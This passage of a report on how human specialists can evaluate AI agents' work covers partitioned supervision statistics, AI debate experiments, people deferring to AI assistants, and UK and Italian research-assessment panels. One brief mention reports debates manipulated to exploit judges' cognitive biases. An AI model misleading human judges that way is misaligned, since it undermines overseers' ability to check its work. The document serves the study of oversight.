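q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

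Suppose there are four options and 300 exclusions, and the AI avoids the excluded option 276 times. Then q = 0.92 and A = 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76. Counting errors gives the same result. The AI picked the excluded option 24 times, and each wrong answer had a one-in-three chance of being the excluded option, so there were probably about 72 wrong answers, or 24% of 300.

Multiplying by three also triples the effect of chance. The standard error is

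(K − 1) × √(q(1 − q)/n) = 3 × √(0.92 × 0.08/300) ≈ 0.047

With 300 full labels, the standard error would be about 0.025. The 95% margin with exclusions is therefore about ±9 points, instead of ±5 with full labels. To match the precision of n full labels, evaluators need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) exclusions, or about 1,089 here. The number needed rises quickly with the number of options. With 16 options and the same accuracy, one full label is worth about 19 exclusions. With 16 options and an AI that is right only 20% of the time, one full label is worth 71.

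### Why chance has to pick the specialist

The formula works only if every wrong option is equally likely to be the excluded one. If specialists could volunteer, they would tend to rule out the most obviously wrong options, which the AI would also avoid. Suppose an AI with 76% accuracy picks the excluded option in one of every ten wrong answers, instead of one in three. Then q rises to 0.976, and the formula gives an accuracy of 93%.

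People asked to pick a wrong label favour some labels over others. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers images with four randomly chosen labels and asked them to pick one that was wrong. Workers favoured "airplane" and "automobile" for one set of images, and easily recognised things such as "pizza" and "torch" for another. When the picture showed a vehicle, they tended to pick an animal as the wrong label. Yin and colleagues' protocol avoids this problem because the specialist doesn't choose which option to consider.

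Picking specialists at random doesn't prevent them from making mistakes. Across four sets of images, the crowd workers excluded the right label between 2.8% and 5.2% of the time. Each such mistake counts against an AI that answered correctly, and the formula magnifies the effect. If 4% of the exclusions in the worked example ruled out the right answer, the estimate would fall from 76% to about 68%, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this error. Specialists should make fewer careless mistakes than the crowd workers, who earned three cents for ten images, but they would also be judging much harder cases.

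### Combining exclusions with full labels

The "yes" answers provide a separate estimate of accuracy, which is simply the share of those questions that the AI got right. Yin and colleagues average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one:

combined estimate = w × (estimate from full labels) + (1 − w) × (estimate from exclusions)

w = V_exclusions / (V_full + V_exclusions)

V is the variance of each estimate, the square of its standard error. With 100 full labels and 300 exclusions at 76% accuracy, the standard errors are 0.043 and 0.047, so w is about 0.55 and the combined standard error is 0.032. Asking 400 yes/no questions therefore gives a margin of about ±6 points, compared with ±4 if someone could supply the right answer to all 400.

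Evaluators have to estimate the variances, since they depend on the unknown accuracy. Estimating them from the same data can introduce a slight bias, which disappears as the sample grows. Yin and colleagues also offer a maximum-likelihood version, which finds the accuracy that makes both sets of results most probable. The two versions gave almost identical estimates in their experiments.

### Exclusions without specialists

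In those experiments, Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from datasets with known answers, so no human specialist ruled anything out. The results can therefore confirm that the formulas work when every exclusion is correct, but not that specialists can supply correct exclusions.

Two of the datasets were meant to resemble work divided among specialists. In one, a model read Japanese companies' financial reports and chose each company's industry from 16 options. In the other, it sorted medical abstracts by type of disease. The table shows the estimated accuracy, with the average standard error in percentage points.

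| Dataset | Full labels only | Exclusions only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports (496) | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 18.0% ± 6.5 |
| Financial reports, extended (3,269) | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

The standard errors in the first row correspond to about 31 full labels and 465 exclusions. The exclusions alone give an estimate of 10.8% with a 95% margin of ±32 points, which makes the estimate almost useless. Adding them to the full labels helped about as much as six more full labels would have. The exclusions were far more useful for the medical abstracts, where there were fewer options and the model was right much more often.

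A single expert could have done either task. A doctor in almost any specialty could probably sort most abstracts by type of disease. Yin and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and say that collecting tasks that no single expert could do would have cost too much.

They also used exclusions to guide software that designs AI agents by trying many versions and keeping the better ones. Evaluators can use q alone to choose between two agents tested on the same exclusions, because the agent with the higher q always has the higher corrected score. Evaluators need the correction only when they want to know how often an agent is right.

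### Cases that don't fit the options

Most agent outputs are not answers to multiple-choice questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that evaluators could convert some open questions into that form, and give debugging as an example. When an online service fails, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs, so the components serve as the list of possible answers. A plan for developing a drug has no such list, so it would make no sense to ask a chemist whether the answer lies in chemistry.

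Even a diagnosis may have more than one right option. A patient can have both heart failure and a lung infection, so two specialists could truthfully say yes. If evaluators asked the cardiologist, they would record "heart" as the right answer and mark an AI that named the lung infection as wrong.

The right option can also be missing from the list. Every specialist would then say no, and any option the AI chose would be wrong. But with four options, the AI would still avoid the excluded one 75% of the time, so the formula would put its accuracy on these questions at 25% instead of zero.

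Fields also overlap. A stroke injures the brain but starts in a blood vessel, so a neurologist and a vascular specialist might both claim it. If each instead thinks it belongs to the other, both could exclude the right answer.

Specialists must also recognise cases from outside their field, and even rare mistakes add up. With four options, three out of four questions go to a specialist in the wrong field. If specialists recognise all their own cases but also claim 5% of everyone else's, about 13% of the "yes" answers will be false. Some versions of the method allow for biased or noisy exclusions, but evaluators would need some cases with known answers to find out how often specialists make each kind of mistake.

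### Asking about the option the AI chose

Evaluators testing only one AI system can use specialists more efficiently by sending each question to the specialist for the option the AI picked. If the AI answers "heart", the cardiologist's yes or no shows whether the AI was right. At 76% accuracy, 300 questions asked this way would give a standard error of 0.025, the same as 300 full labels, compared with about 0.036 if each question went to a random specialist.

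The random method has two advantages that may justify the loss of precision. Its labels don't depend on any AI's answers, so evaluators can reuse them to test other systems. Specialists also can't infer what the AI answered. If evaluators asked only about the AI's choices, specialists would soon realise this and might start to defer to the AI. Evaluators could make the AI's choice harder to guess by also asking about other options, but this would take more expert time.

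### Giving one judge an AI assistant

Evaluators could help one person judge an answer outside their own field instead of dividing the question among specialists. Without help, people often do little better than guessing on such answers. An AI assistant might criticise the answer or collect evidence about it. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right, in the hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing it.

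*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read the AI's arguments, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison group, a single copy argued for one statement, which could be the false one.

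Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. But the debate group started below the 50% that blind guessing would score. The group's percentages correspond to 92 people, so the 95% interval for its final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%. Because that interval includes 50%, the result does not establish that the group ended up more accurate than guessing.

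Combining several people's verdicts looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by confidence, small groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debate. Discussion among judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

Evaluators might also keep only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. In this experiment, verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), however, researchers manipulated debates to exploit a bias, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

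The topic probably matters too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which included claims about COVID-19, human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate. Most people had already heard arguments about COVID-19, but most have probably not heard any about mirror life.

AI judges answered Carro and colleagues' questions much more accurately than people did, even before seeing a debate. Five commercial models, all weaker than the debaters, were right 85% to 93% of the time. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. An evaluator would have learned more by asking one of these models directly than by showing a debate to a layperson. That may not hold for new research or a confidential contract, because many of the facts in these questions were probably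 in the models' training data.

### When the help makes people defer

Judges in real evaluations will often know the AI's answer and may expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias*, using questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its initial answers were right 75% of the time.

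In one experiment, 192 people questioned an AI model before giving their final answers. They were right 71% of the time, which is less often than if they had always accepted the AI's initial answer. Half of them had first read the AI's arguments for both options, which made no clear difference overall but helped when the AI's initial answer was wrong.

Participants in the other experiment had much more time. Each of the 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, and for each one they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. In total, the freelancers did roughly 1,700 hours of research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

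The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for any part of an answer became more confident in its conclusion. The lists may have failed partly because they were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would help a non-expert.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the spread suggests that choosing good researchers could matter more than giving everyone an assistant.

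Help can work if it leaves the verdict to the person. In Jain, Bridgers and colleagues' *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, people checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time.

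Sending only those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. The gain is probably a little smaller than it looks, because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on.

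Even the evidence stopped helping as the raters gained practice, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. Checking a sentence against web pages is also much easier than judging a legal argument or a clinical trial design. The raters were members of the public screened for general competence, so the study doesn't show whether specialists would benefit in the same way.

Noticing an AI's mistake doesn't always lead people to correct their own judgment. The teaching experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with the errors researchers had planted among the AI's verdicts. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, compared with 17% after seeing a correct verdict. Evaluators who give judges an AI assistant should therefore record both the judges' final ratings and their opinion of the AI's advice.

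### Errors where the fields meet

Specialists can each approve their part of a piece of work even when the parts don't fit together. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied figures in pound-force seconds and another program treated them as newton-seconds. The first program's figures were correct in its own units, and the second program's formulas would have worked if the figures had been in newton-seconds.

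An agent could make the same kind of mistake in a plan for selling a company. The tax section might use a closing date in March, because a tax relief ends in April, while the financial model uses one in June. Even if a tax lawyer confirmed that the relief applies in March and an accountant confirmed that the model adds up, the plan would still overstate what the owners receive.

If an error like this leads to a wrong choice on a multiple-choice question, Yin and colleagues' method counts it like any other wrong answer. But the sale plan isn't multiple choice, and if evaluators simply divide it among specialists, nobody is responsible for checking that the two dates match. Human research panels face a similar difficulty with interdisciplinary work.

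Such errors can make a panel's results look much too good. Suppose a plan has three parts, each sound 95% of the time, and two places where one part depends on another, each handled correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, specialists who judge their own parts perfectly will approve every part in 86% of plans (0.95³), but only 69% of plans will be sound as a whole (0.95³ × 0.9²).

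A debate might expose the conflict between March and June if one of the models noticed it. The experiments above offer little evidence on whether it would, because people judged single statements or short answers rather than long work that spans several fields.

AI reviewers can find some contradictions within a document. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Only an AI reviewer noticed that one paper's abstract claimed a device had "no passivation", meaning no protective coating, while a figure caption described a coating. Another AI reviewer caught a heart rate that was impossible for a healthy adult. These are individual successes, so they don't show how many contradictions AI reviewers miss.

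Finding a contradiction is also easier when both statements are explicit. If the closing date in the financial model is only implied by the timing of a payment, a reviewer has to work it out before comparing it with the tax section. Specialists could help by listing the assumptions from other fields that their verdicts depend on. The tax lawyer would write "approved if the sale closes before April", and someone with no knowledge of tax law could then check the date in the financial model.

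## National research assessment: expert panels that grade every discipline

Several governments grade research from every academic discipline and use the results to decide how much public money each university receives. No official could judge all of it, so governments recruit panels of specialists and give them a common scale. These assessments have run for decades and are the closest human precedent for judging work from many fields at once.

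### How the UK's panels divide the work

The UK assesses university research through the Research Excellence Framework (REF). REF 2021's *Summary report across the four main panels* (2022) describes 34 subject panels, supervised by four main panels for medicine and life sciences, physical sciences and engineering, social sciences, and arts and humanities. Universities submitted about 185,600 outputs, such as articles, books and performances. According to the Science Media Centre, the panels had 900 academic members and 220 members who use research outside universities. Even if only one academic read each output, each academic would have to read about 206 on average.

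Panels gave each output between one and four stars or left it unclassified. Four stars means "world-leading" and three means "internationally excellent". Across the UK, 35.9% of outputs received four stars, 46.8% three, 15.4% two and 1.6% one, with 0.3% unclassified. Panels also graded each department's research environment and its impact outside academia.

The organisers recruited panel members in two stages, according to *REF2021 the countdown*, a REF 2021 presentation from before the assessment. The first members wrote the grading criteria. The organisers then asked universities what they planned to submit and recruited more assessors to match. Anyone who samples outputs from an open-ended mix of fields likewise can't know which experts they need until they know roughly what the sample will contain.

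To keep standards consistent, each subject panel and main panel held calibration exercises. The main panel chairs then met with two or three more members from each main panel and reviewed examples from all four. Main panel members also attended subject panels' meetings, and the chairs compared scoring trends. The summary report concludes that the calibration exercises "provided reassurance" that panels were drawing grade boundaries consistently. It doesn't include figures on how often people from different fields gave the same output the same grade.

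Each subject panel had at least two advisers on interdisciplinary work. Each main panel had an interdisciplinary lead, who helped panels consult one another and oversaw a separate calibration exercise for interdisciplinary outputs. A panel that lacked the expertise to assess an output could ask another panel for help.

REF 2021's *Overview Report by Main Panel B and Sub-panels 7 to 12* (2022) says that universities flagged outputs as interdisciplinary very inconsistently. The physical science and engineering panels found many more interdisciplinary outputs themselves, and reported that they could assess the vast majority without going outside the subject panels. They may be right, but a panel judging its own abilities may not notice which expertise it lacks.

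### What the grading cost

A review by the consultancy Technopolis put the total cost of REF 2021 at £471 million. UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published* breaks this down into £17 million for the funding bodies, £24 million for panel members' time and £430 million for universities to prepare their submissions. Panel members' time was therefore about 5% of the total, or £129 per output. The figure per output would be lower if we left out the time panels spent on impact and environment. It is not far from the $86 of expert time that a single GDPval comparison took.

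Technopolis estimated that the 2021 REF cost £471 million, which was about £6,000 for each researcher submitted and 3–4% of the funding that depends on the results. The 2014 exercise cost £246 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Cost of REF doubled to £471 million for 2021 exercise* (2023). Most of the money paid for universities to choose and present their work, an expense that evaluators would avoid by drawing their own random sample.

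In the 2021 REF, a university had to submit an average of 2.5 outputs per full-time researcher, with at least one and at most five from each person. In 2023 the funding bodies published initial plans for the next REF, due in 2029, that removed those individual limits. This would give universities even more control over which outputs the panels see.

### Italy's random sample of articles

Italy's national assessment, the VQR, produced evidence that the REF didn't, because its organisers graded the same random sample by two methods. The assessment for 2004–10 covered almost 185,000 outputs, according to *Evaluating scientific research in Italy* (Ancaiani, Anfossi and colleagues, 2015), a paper by staff of the assessment agency, ANVUR. Sending every output to experts would have been expensive, so in the sciences and engineering the agency graded most journal articles by formula.

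The formula graded an article by how often other papers had cited it and how often papers cite the journal that published it. If both numbers were high, the article was graded "excellent". If they conflicted, as when a little-known journal had published a widely cited article, the formula gave no grade and two expert referees reviewed the article. Experts also graded books and nearly all work in the humanities. The agency then averaged the formula's and the experts' grades together for each department.

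That average is fair only if the two methods give similar grades, or if they differ randomly rather than in a consistent direction. To check this, the agency used both methods to grade a random sample of 9,199 of 99,005 articles, with each field represented in proportion to its size. It repeated the test with 7,667 of the 77,159 articles submitted for 2011–14.

Comparing Italy's formula with expert referees is the same test as comparing an automated grader with experts on a sample of agent outputs. The formula left conflicting cases ungraded, much as a model can pass uncertain cases to a person. Italy also collected two referees' scores for each article, so we can compare the formula's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Bao and colleagues' survey of scientists lacked that comparison.

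In *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018), which they later revised using the agency's raw data, Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao calculated weighted kappa for each field. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The table shows their results for 2004–10, for articles that the formula could grade.

| Field | Articles | Formula and experts' final grade | One referee and the other |
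|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and informatics | 438 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Physics | 1,212 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Chemistry | 778 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Earth sciences | 377 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Biology | 1,058 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Medicine | 1,602 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Agricultural and veterinary sciences | 425 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Civil engineering | 198 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Industrial and information engineering | 919 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
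| Economics and statistics | 590 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| All | 7,597 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Overall agreement was lower for 2011–14, at 0.26 between the formula and the experts and 0.24 between referees. The agency had moved from four grades to five, which may explain part of the drop.

### The dispute over what the sample showed

The agency concluded that agreement was "more than adequate" and fully justified using both methods. Baccini and De Nicolao (2015), in *Do they agree?*, examined the published figures and concluded the opposite. They pointed out that such kappas are "fair" at best under published guidelines, and "unacceptable" under some. These labels are too inconsistent to establish whether the agreement was adequate.

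Ancaiani and colleagues also argued that combining the formula with expert review was more reliable than combining two referees, because the formula agreed with the experts more closely than the referees agreed with each other. The table shows this closer agreement in seven of ten fields. The agency claimed that this was always the case for 2011–14, but its own figures show that the referees agreed with each other slightly more closely in economics and psychology.

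But the comparison favours the formula. Each referee's score is compared with one other referee's score, whereas the formula's grade is compared with a verdict that combines two referees, and combining scores averages out some of their individual quirks. If any two referees' scores have a correlation of r, a third referee of the same quality would have this correlation with the average of the first two:

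r / √((1 + r) / 2)

Kappa isn't exactly a correlation, but treating it as one gives a rough guide. With r = 0.28, the expected agreement is 0.28 / 0.8 = 0.35, almost the same as the 0.34 in the table. So Italy's formula matched the experts about as well as one more referee would have. Even that is generous, because the referees could see each article's citations and journal, and some may have relied on the same numbers as the formula.

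In *A letter on Ancaiani et al. 'Evaluating scientific research in Italy'*, Baccini and De Nicolao (2017) also objected that the agency had calculated kappa without the 1,602 sampled articles that the formula couldn't grade, and hadn't said so. They estimated that including these articles would reduce kappa to between 0.07 and 0.15. Once they had the raw data, Baccini and colleagues counted the articles as disagreements and found an overall kappa of 0.23, with values between 0.13 and 0.24 outside economics.

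Leaving these articles out is reasonable when testing the system the agency used, because it sent such articles to experts anyway. But the resulting kappa would be misleading as evidence that a formula could replace experts altogether. Referees also agreed less about the excluded articles, with a kappa of 0.19 compared with 0.28 for the rest, so the articles the formula left ungraded included some of the hardest to grade.

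The strongest objection is that the experts gave lower grades than the formula on average. Random disagreements tend to cancel out when a department has hundreds of articles, but a consistent difference does not. Suppose experts score everything 0.2 points lower than the formula on a scale from 0 to 1. If they grade 10% of one department's outputs and 60% of another's, the two averages will differ by 0.10 even when the work is equally good. Baccini and colleagues found that fields with more expert grading tended to score lower. They can't tell how much of this is due to the method, because the work that went to experts might also have been weaker.

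Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo (2020) replied to the more general criticism in *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level*. They compared whole institutions and found that metrics and peer review usually agreed more than they did for single articles. Two of the three authors worked for the agency. This result would be expected if much of the disagreement is random. It would justify using a formula to compare institutions in the same field, but not to grade a single article, and it doesn't solve the problem of mixing two methods in different proportions.

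The agency could have used its sample to reduce that problem. It had expert grades and formula grades for the same random articles in every field, which is all that the difference estimator described earlier requires. Subtracting the average gap in each field from the formula's grades would have aligned the two methods' average grades in that field. Instead the agency used the sample to decide whether its system was valid, which can't be determined from a kappa without an estimate of the gap.

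### Why economics looked better

Economics and statistics had by far the highest agreement between bibliometric evaluation and informed peer review for 2004–10. *Bibliometric evaluation vs. informed peer review* (Bertocchi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2015) describes this agreement as "fair to good" and reports no systematic difference between the two methods. Four of the five authors had led the economics panel or its subpanels, and the fifth was the panel's assistant.

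Their panel had changed the procedure. It graded articles using a journal ranking it had drawn up itself, and it gave that ranking to the referees, who could then look up the grade the formula would give. When the two referees disagreed, panel members chose the final grade. Baccini and De Nicolao calculate that panel members decided at least 326 of the 590 grades, assuming they never overruled referees who agreed. The people who designed the automated grader therefore also supplied many of the expert grades used to test it.

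Bertocchi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate real agreement from the influence of the journal's name, and they don't claim that a formula can replace expert review. They tested whether the journal's reputation dominated the referees' judgments and concluded that it didn't. But in the 2011–14 assessment, economics followed the same procedure as other fields, and its kappa fell from 0.54 to 0.31, while the overall kappa fell only from 0.34 to 0.26. This suggests that the earlier procedure had inflated agreement in economics considerably.

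The later sample was incomplete. For 2004–10, refereeing was part of the official assessment, so every sampled article received a grade. The agency ran the 2011–14 test after the assessment had finished, and 503 articles went ungraded because referees declined or didn't respond in time. In medicine 15% of the sample was missing, compared with 1% in physics. A sample drawn in proportion to each field can therefore end up out of proportion, and nobody knows whether the missing articles were harder to judge.

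Outsiders waited years for the data they needed to check these results. Baccini and De Nicolao asked for the raw data in February 2014 and had received no reply when they published their first critique. The agency released the anonymised grades in April 2019, after a new request.

### Experts who are close to the topic

The REF and VQR assigned outputs to people in the right field, but people within a field vary widely in how closely their expertise matches a particular topic. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested whether the closeness of that match affects scores. They ran a real research grant competition at a leading university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Random assignment matters because organisers normally choose the evaluators and might send the strongest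 proposals to the closest specialists.

Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own expertise. Boudreau and colleagues argue that self-interest doesn't explain the pattern, and that distance from an evaluator's expertise doesn't simply make scores noisier. One plausible explanation is that specialists notice problems other evaluators miss.

This seems to conflict with the survey by Bao and colleagues, in which scientists were more willing to pursue AI ideas that resembled their own hypotheses. But working on the same topic as someone is different from agreeing with them. An expert on group lending could judge most papers on the subject harshly and still be generous to one that reaches their own conclusion.

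Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) used grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health to try to separate reviewers' knowledge from their favouritism. Li treated reviewers as close to an applicant's work if they had cited it. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones, so Li compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. Applicants with more permanent close reviewers were more likely to win funding than the quality of their proposals would predict. But these reviewers were also better at distinguishing strong proposals from weak ones, and on balance their knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Li measured quality by later publications and citations, so the weaknesses of those measures also affect the result.

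If experts grade more strictly when the work is close to their own specialty, the way organisers match experts to outputs can also create false differences between fields. Suppose a panel has a specialist for every branch of physics but only two historians to cover all of history. The physicists will usually grade work closer to their specialties, so physics could receive lower grades than history even if the work is equally good.

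### Whether "excellent" means the same in history and physics

A field's average grade depends on the work and on the people grading it. In the simplest case, we could write

average grade = quality of the work + generosity of the panel

If each panel grades only its own field, the grades can't separate the two terms, and grading more papers in each field wouldn't help. The same problem arises with the social scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey.

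Having people from several panels grade the same outputs could help, and the REF's cross-panel calibration attempts this. But a physicist without expertise in history can check only that the historians' reasons for awarding four stars fit the written definition, and has to accept their word that an archive is important or an interpretation new. Interdisciplinary outputs allow a better comparison, because both panels can judge them competently. If the historians consistently grade these outputs higher than the physicists do, the historians are probably more generous. However, history and physics panels could both judge only a few outputs, and those may be unlike the rest of either field.

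In its 2004–10 assessment, Italy tried to avoid the problem by defining grades relative to the world's work in each field. "Excellent" meant the top 20%, "good" the next 20%, "acceptable" the next 10% and "limited" the bottom half. A physics article and a history book could then both be "excellent" without anyone deciding which contributed more. The grades would compare each work's position within its own field, which is easier to judge than its value.

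Even this was difficult. Experts had to estimate how a piece of work ranked among everything published worldwide. The formula applied the percentages to citations and journals separately, and the share of articles that scored well on both varied between fields, so "excellent" was easier to reach in some fields than others. The agency knew this and in 2014 published adjusted scores for comparing fields within the same broad area.

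Comparisons within one field are much less affected by these problems. If the physics panel is lenient, it is presumably lenient towards every physics department, so the difference between two departments is still informative. The comparison fails, however, if the panel's strictest members grade one department and its most generous members grade the other. It is also safe to say that a university is further above the national average in physics than in history, as long as nobody treats that as a comparison of the two fields' quality.

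A single average over all fields is less reliable. Suppose the physics panel gives four stars to 45% of outputs and the history panel to 35%, and two universities are average in both subjects. One submits 80% physics and 20% history, so 43% of its outputs receive four stars. The other submits 20% physics and 80% history, so 37% of its outputs do. The six-point gap comes entirely from the mix of subjects, and it doesn't reflect a difference in quality if the physics panel is simply more generous.

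Using the same field weights for both universities removes the gap. If W is the weight of field h, q the quality of each university's work in it and b the panel's generosity, the difference between universities A and B is

Σ Wₕ(q_Aₕ + bₕ) − Σ Wₕ(q_Bₕ + bₕ) = Σ Wₕ(q_Aₕ − q_Bₕ)

If the same panels grade two AI agents' work on the same tasks, each panel's generosity cancels out of the difference between the agents' grades. The agents could therefore be compared across all fields even if nobody knows which panels are strict, though each agent's own average would still depend on the panels. The comparison assumes that a panel's generosity adds the same amount to every grade. If one panel uses the whole scale and another gives nearly everything three stars, the first will have more influence on the overall difference.

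### How research submissions differ from agent outputs

Universities submitted what they considered their best work to the REF, so its 185,600 outputs are not a random sample of British research, and the 82.7% with at least three stars is weak evidence of the quality of an ordinary paper. Changes in the selection rules can also look like changes in quality. REF 2021's *Overview report by Main Panel D and Sub-panels 25 to 34* (2022) says that the share of world-leading work in the arts and humanities rose from 30% in 2014 to 41% in 2021, and attributes some of the rise to new submission rules. The Italian samples were random, but only among outputs that researchers had already chosen as their best three, or best two for 2011–14.

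Most of the articles had also already passed a journal's peer review, so REF panels could concentrate on how important and original the work was without rerunning its analyses. Each academic on a panel had more than 200 outputs to assess, which left little time for anything else. An agent's report may have had no earlier reader, so assessors first have to establish whether its claims are true, which takes much longer than judging importance and originality.

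Research assessments are also slow. The last two REFs were seven years apart, and panels spent about a year grading. Many of the outputs were several years old by then, which gave other researchers time to find mistakes and cite the useful papers. A company may replace an AI model within months, so a panel working at this pace would be grading a model that few people still used.

Every output in these assessments also has authors who risk their reputation if it is wrong, and whose employer has a financial reason to care. Italy's rules gave zero points to an output in the bottom half of its field, but deducted half a point from the institution for a missing output and two points for a fraudulent or plagiarised one, as much as two excellent articles could earn. Such penalties discourage bad submissions before any expert reads them. An agent has no salary or reputation to lose, so a similar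 penalty would have to fall on the company that built it or the person who submitted its work.

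## How to organise evaluators who each know one field

None of the seven cases combined a random sample of agents' real work, judges from the relevant fields, and a measure of how many errors those judges missed. The table compares what each one did.

| Case | Frame | Selection | Judge | Time per judgment | Agreement between judges | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 mostly digital occupations | Professionals wrote up tasks from their own work | Someone in the same occupation | 1 to 2 hours | 71%, counting some ties as half | Which deliverables professionals prefer on 220 tasks |
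| Survey of scientists | Preprints in four fields | Five dissimilar ideas per preprint, with usable ratings from 4.7% of the scientists invited | An author of the preprint | Under 3 minutes | Not measured | What scientists look for in an AI idea |
| Kosmos | Three reports | Unexplained choice of reports | Scientists who redid the analysis or searched the literature | Not reported | Not reported | How accurate the statements in those reports are |
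| OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | About 4,000 problems | Results OpenAI considered significant | Lean for some, volunteers for the rest | Days to months | Not measured | Whether a particular theorem is true |
| Agents' Last Exam and JobBench | Projects experts offered, or duties workers wanted to hand over | Organisers' choice | A program or AI model applying experts' criteria | Almost no expert time once the criteria exist | Not reported | Whether agents meet those criteria |
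| Partitioned supervision | Questions with known answers | Existing datasets | Simulated specialists | None | None | That the formulas work if every exclusion is right |
| UK and Italian research assessment | Work that universities submitted | The UK graded everything, and Italy also tested a random sample | Specialists in the field | Not reported | Kappa of 0.28 between Italian referees | Comparisons within one field |

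Only the Italian assessment drew a random sample from a complete list, and that list contained articles written by people, who had already chosen their best work. GDPval and the Italian assessment were the only two that measured how far experts agree about the same output, and both found modest agreement. More than half of 284 papers that evaluated long AI-written text didn't report whether their human reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they settled disagreements, according to an analysis cited by the software engineer Spurthi Tallam in a Hindustan Times column.

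The time needed to judge an output varies greatly, mostly with how much the evaluator has to check. An hour is a reasonable allowance for a memo or a spreadsheet but far too little for a long proof.

### From a log to a sample

Evaluators could start with a log of every output an agent finished in a set period, such as three months. An AI model would sort the outputs into fields by their content and flag any that draw on several fields. Evaluators would then sample outputs at random within each field, at a higher rate where errors could do the most harm, and weight the results to correct for the unequal rates.

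The model will put some outputs in the wrong field. A tax specialist who receives a question about pension law can return it within a minute or two, and the evaluators can send it to someone else. The evaluators should keep the output in the sample with its original weight, but one mislabelled output can then have a large effect on the estimate for a small field. Suppose the log contains 10,000 outputs labelled legal and 90,000 labelled business, and evaluators draw 40 from each. Each legal output then represents 250 outputs, and each business output represents 2,250. If one of the 40 business outputs turns out to be a contract, it will count for about 18% of the estimate for legal work. It is therefore worth checking a few hundred of the model's labels by hand before the draw.

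Sometimes no suitable expert is available. If evaluators know this in advance, they can remove the field from the sampling frame and say that the results don't cover it. If they find out after drawing the sample, they shouldn't replace the output with one that is easier to match with an expert, because outputs that are hard to match may be unusually good or bad. They can report a range instead. If 10% of the sample (by weight) goes ungraded and experts pass 70% of the rest, the success rate is between 63% (if every ungraded output would fail) and 73% (if every one would pass).

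Experts also need a separate verdict, like "unsure" in the Kosmos check, for outputs they read but cannot judge. Counting these outputs as failures would make the agent look worse, and dropping them could make it look better.

### Second grades and disagreements

Evaluators should assign outputs at random among the specialists in a field, so that the strictest specialist doesn't receive all the outputs of one kind. Each specialist grades the output as the user received it, using the field's written criteria, and gives reasons. A second specialist does the same for a random share of outputs, without seeing the first grade.

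When the two reviewers disagree, a panel decides. Tallam recommends finding out why they disagreed instead of just taking a majority vote. If one of them missed a date, the panel can correct the verdict. If the criteria left out an important deadline, the panel should add it and have earlier outputs rechecked. Tallam argues that the organisation running the agent should settle disagreements about priorities, such as whether a customer service bot should offer a refund immediately or first try to fix the problem.

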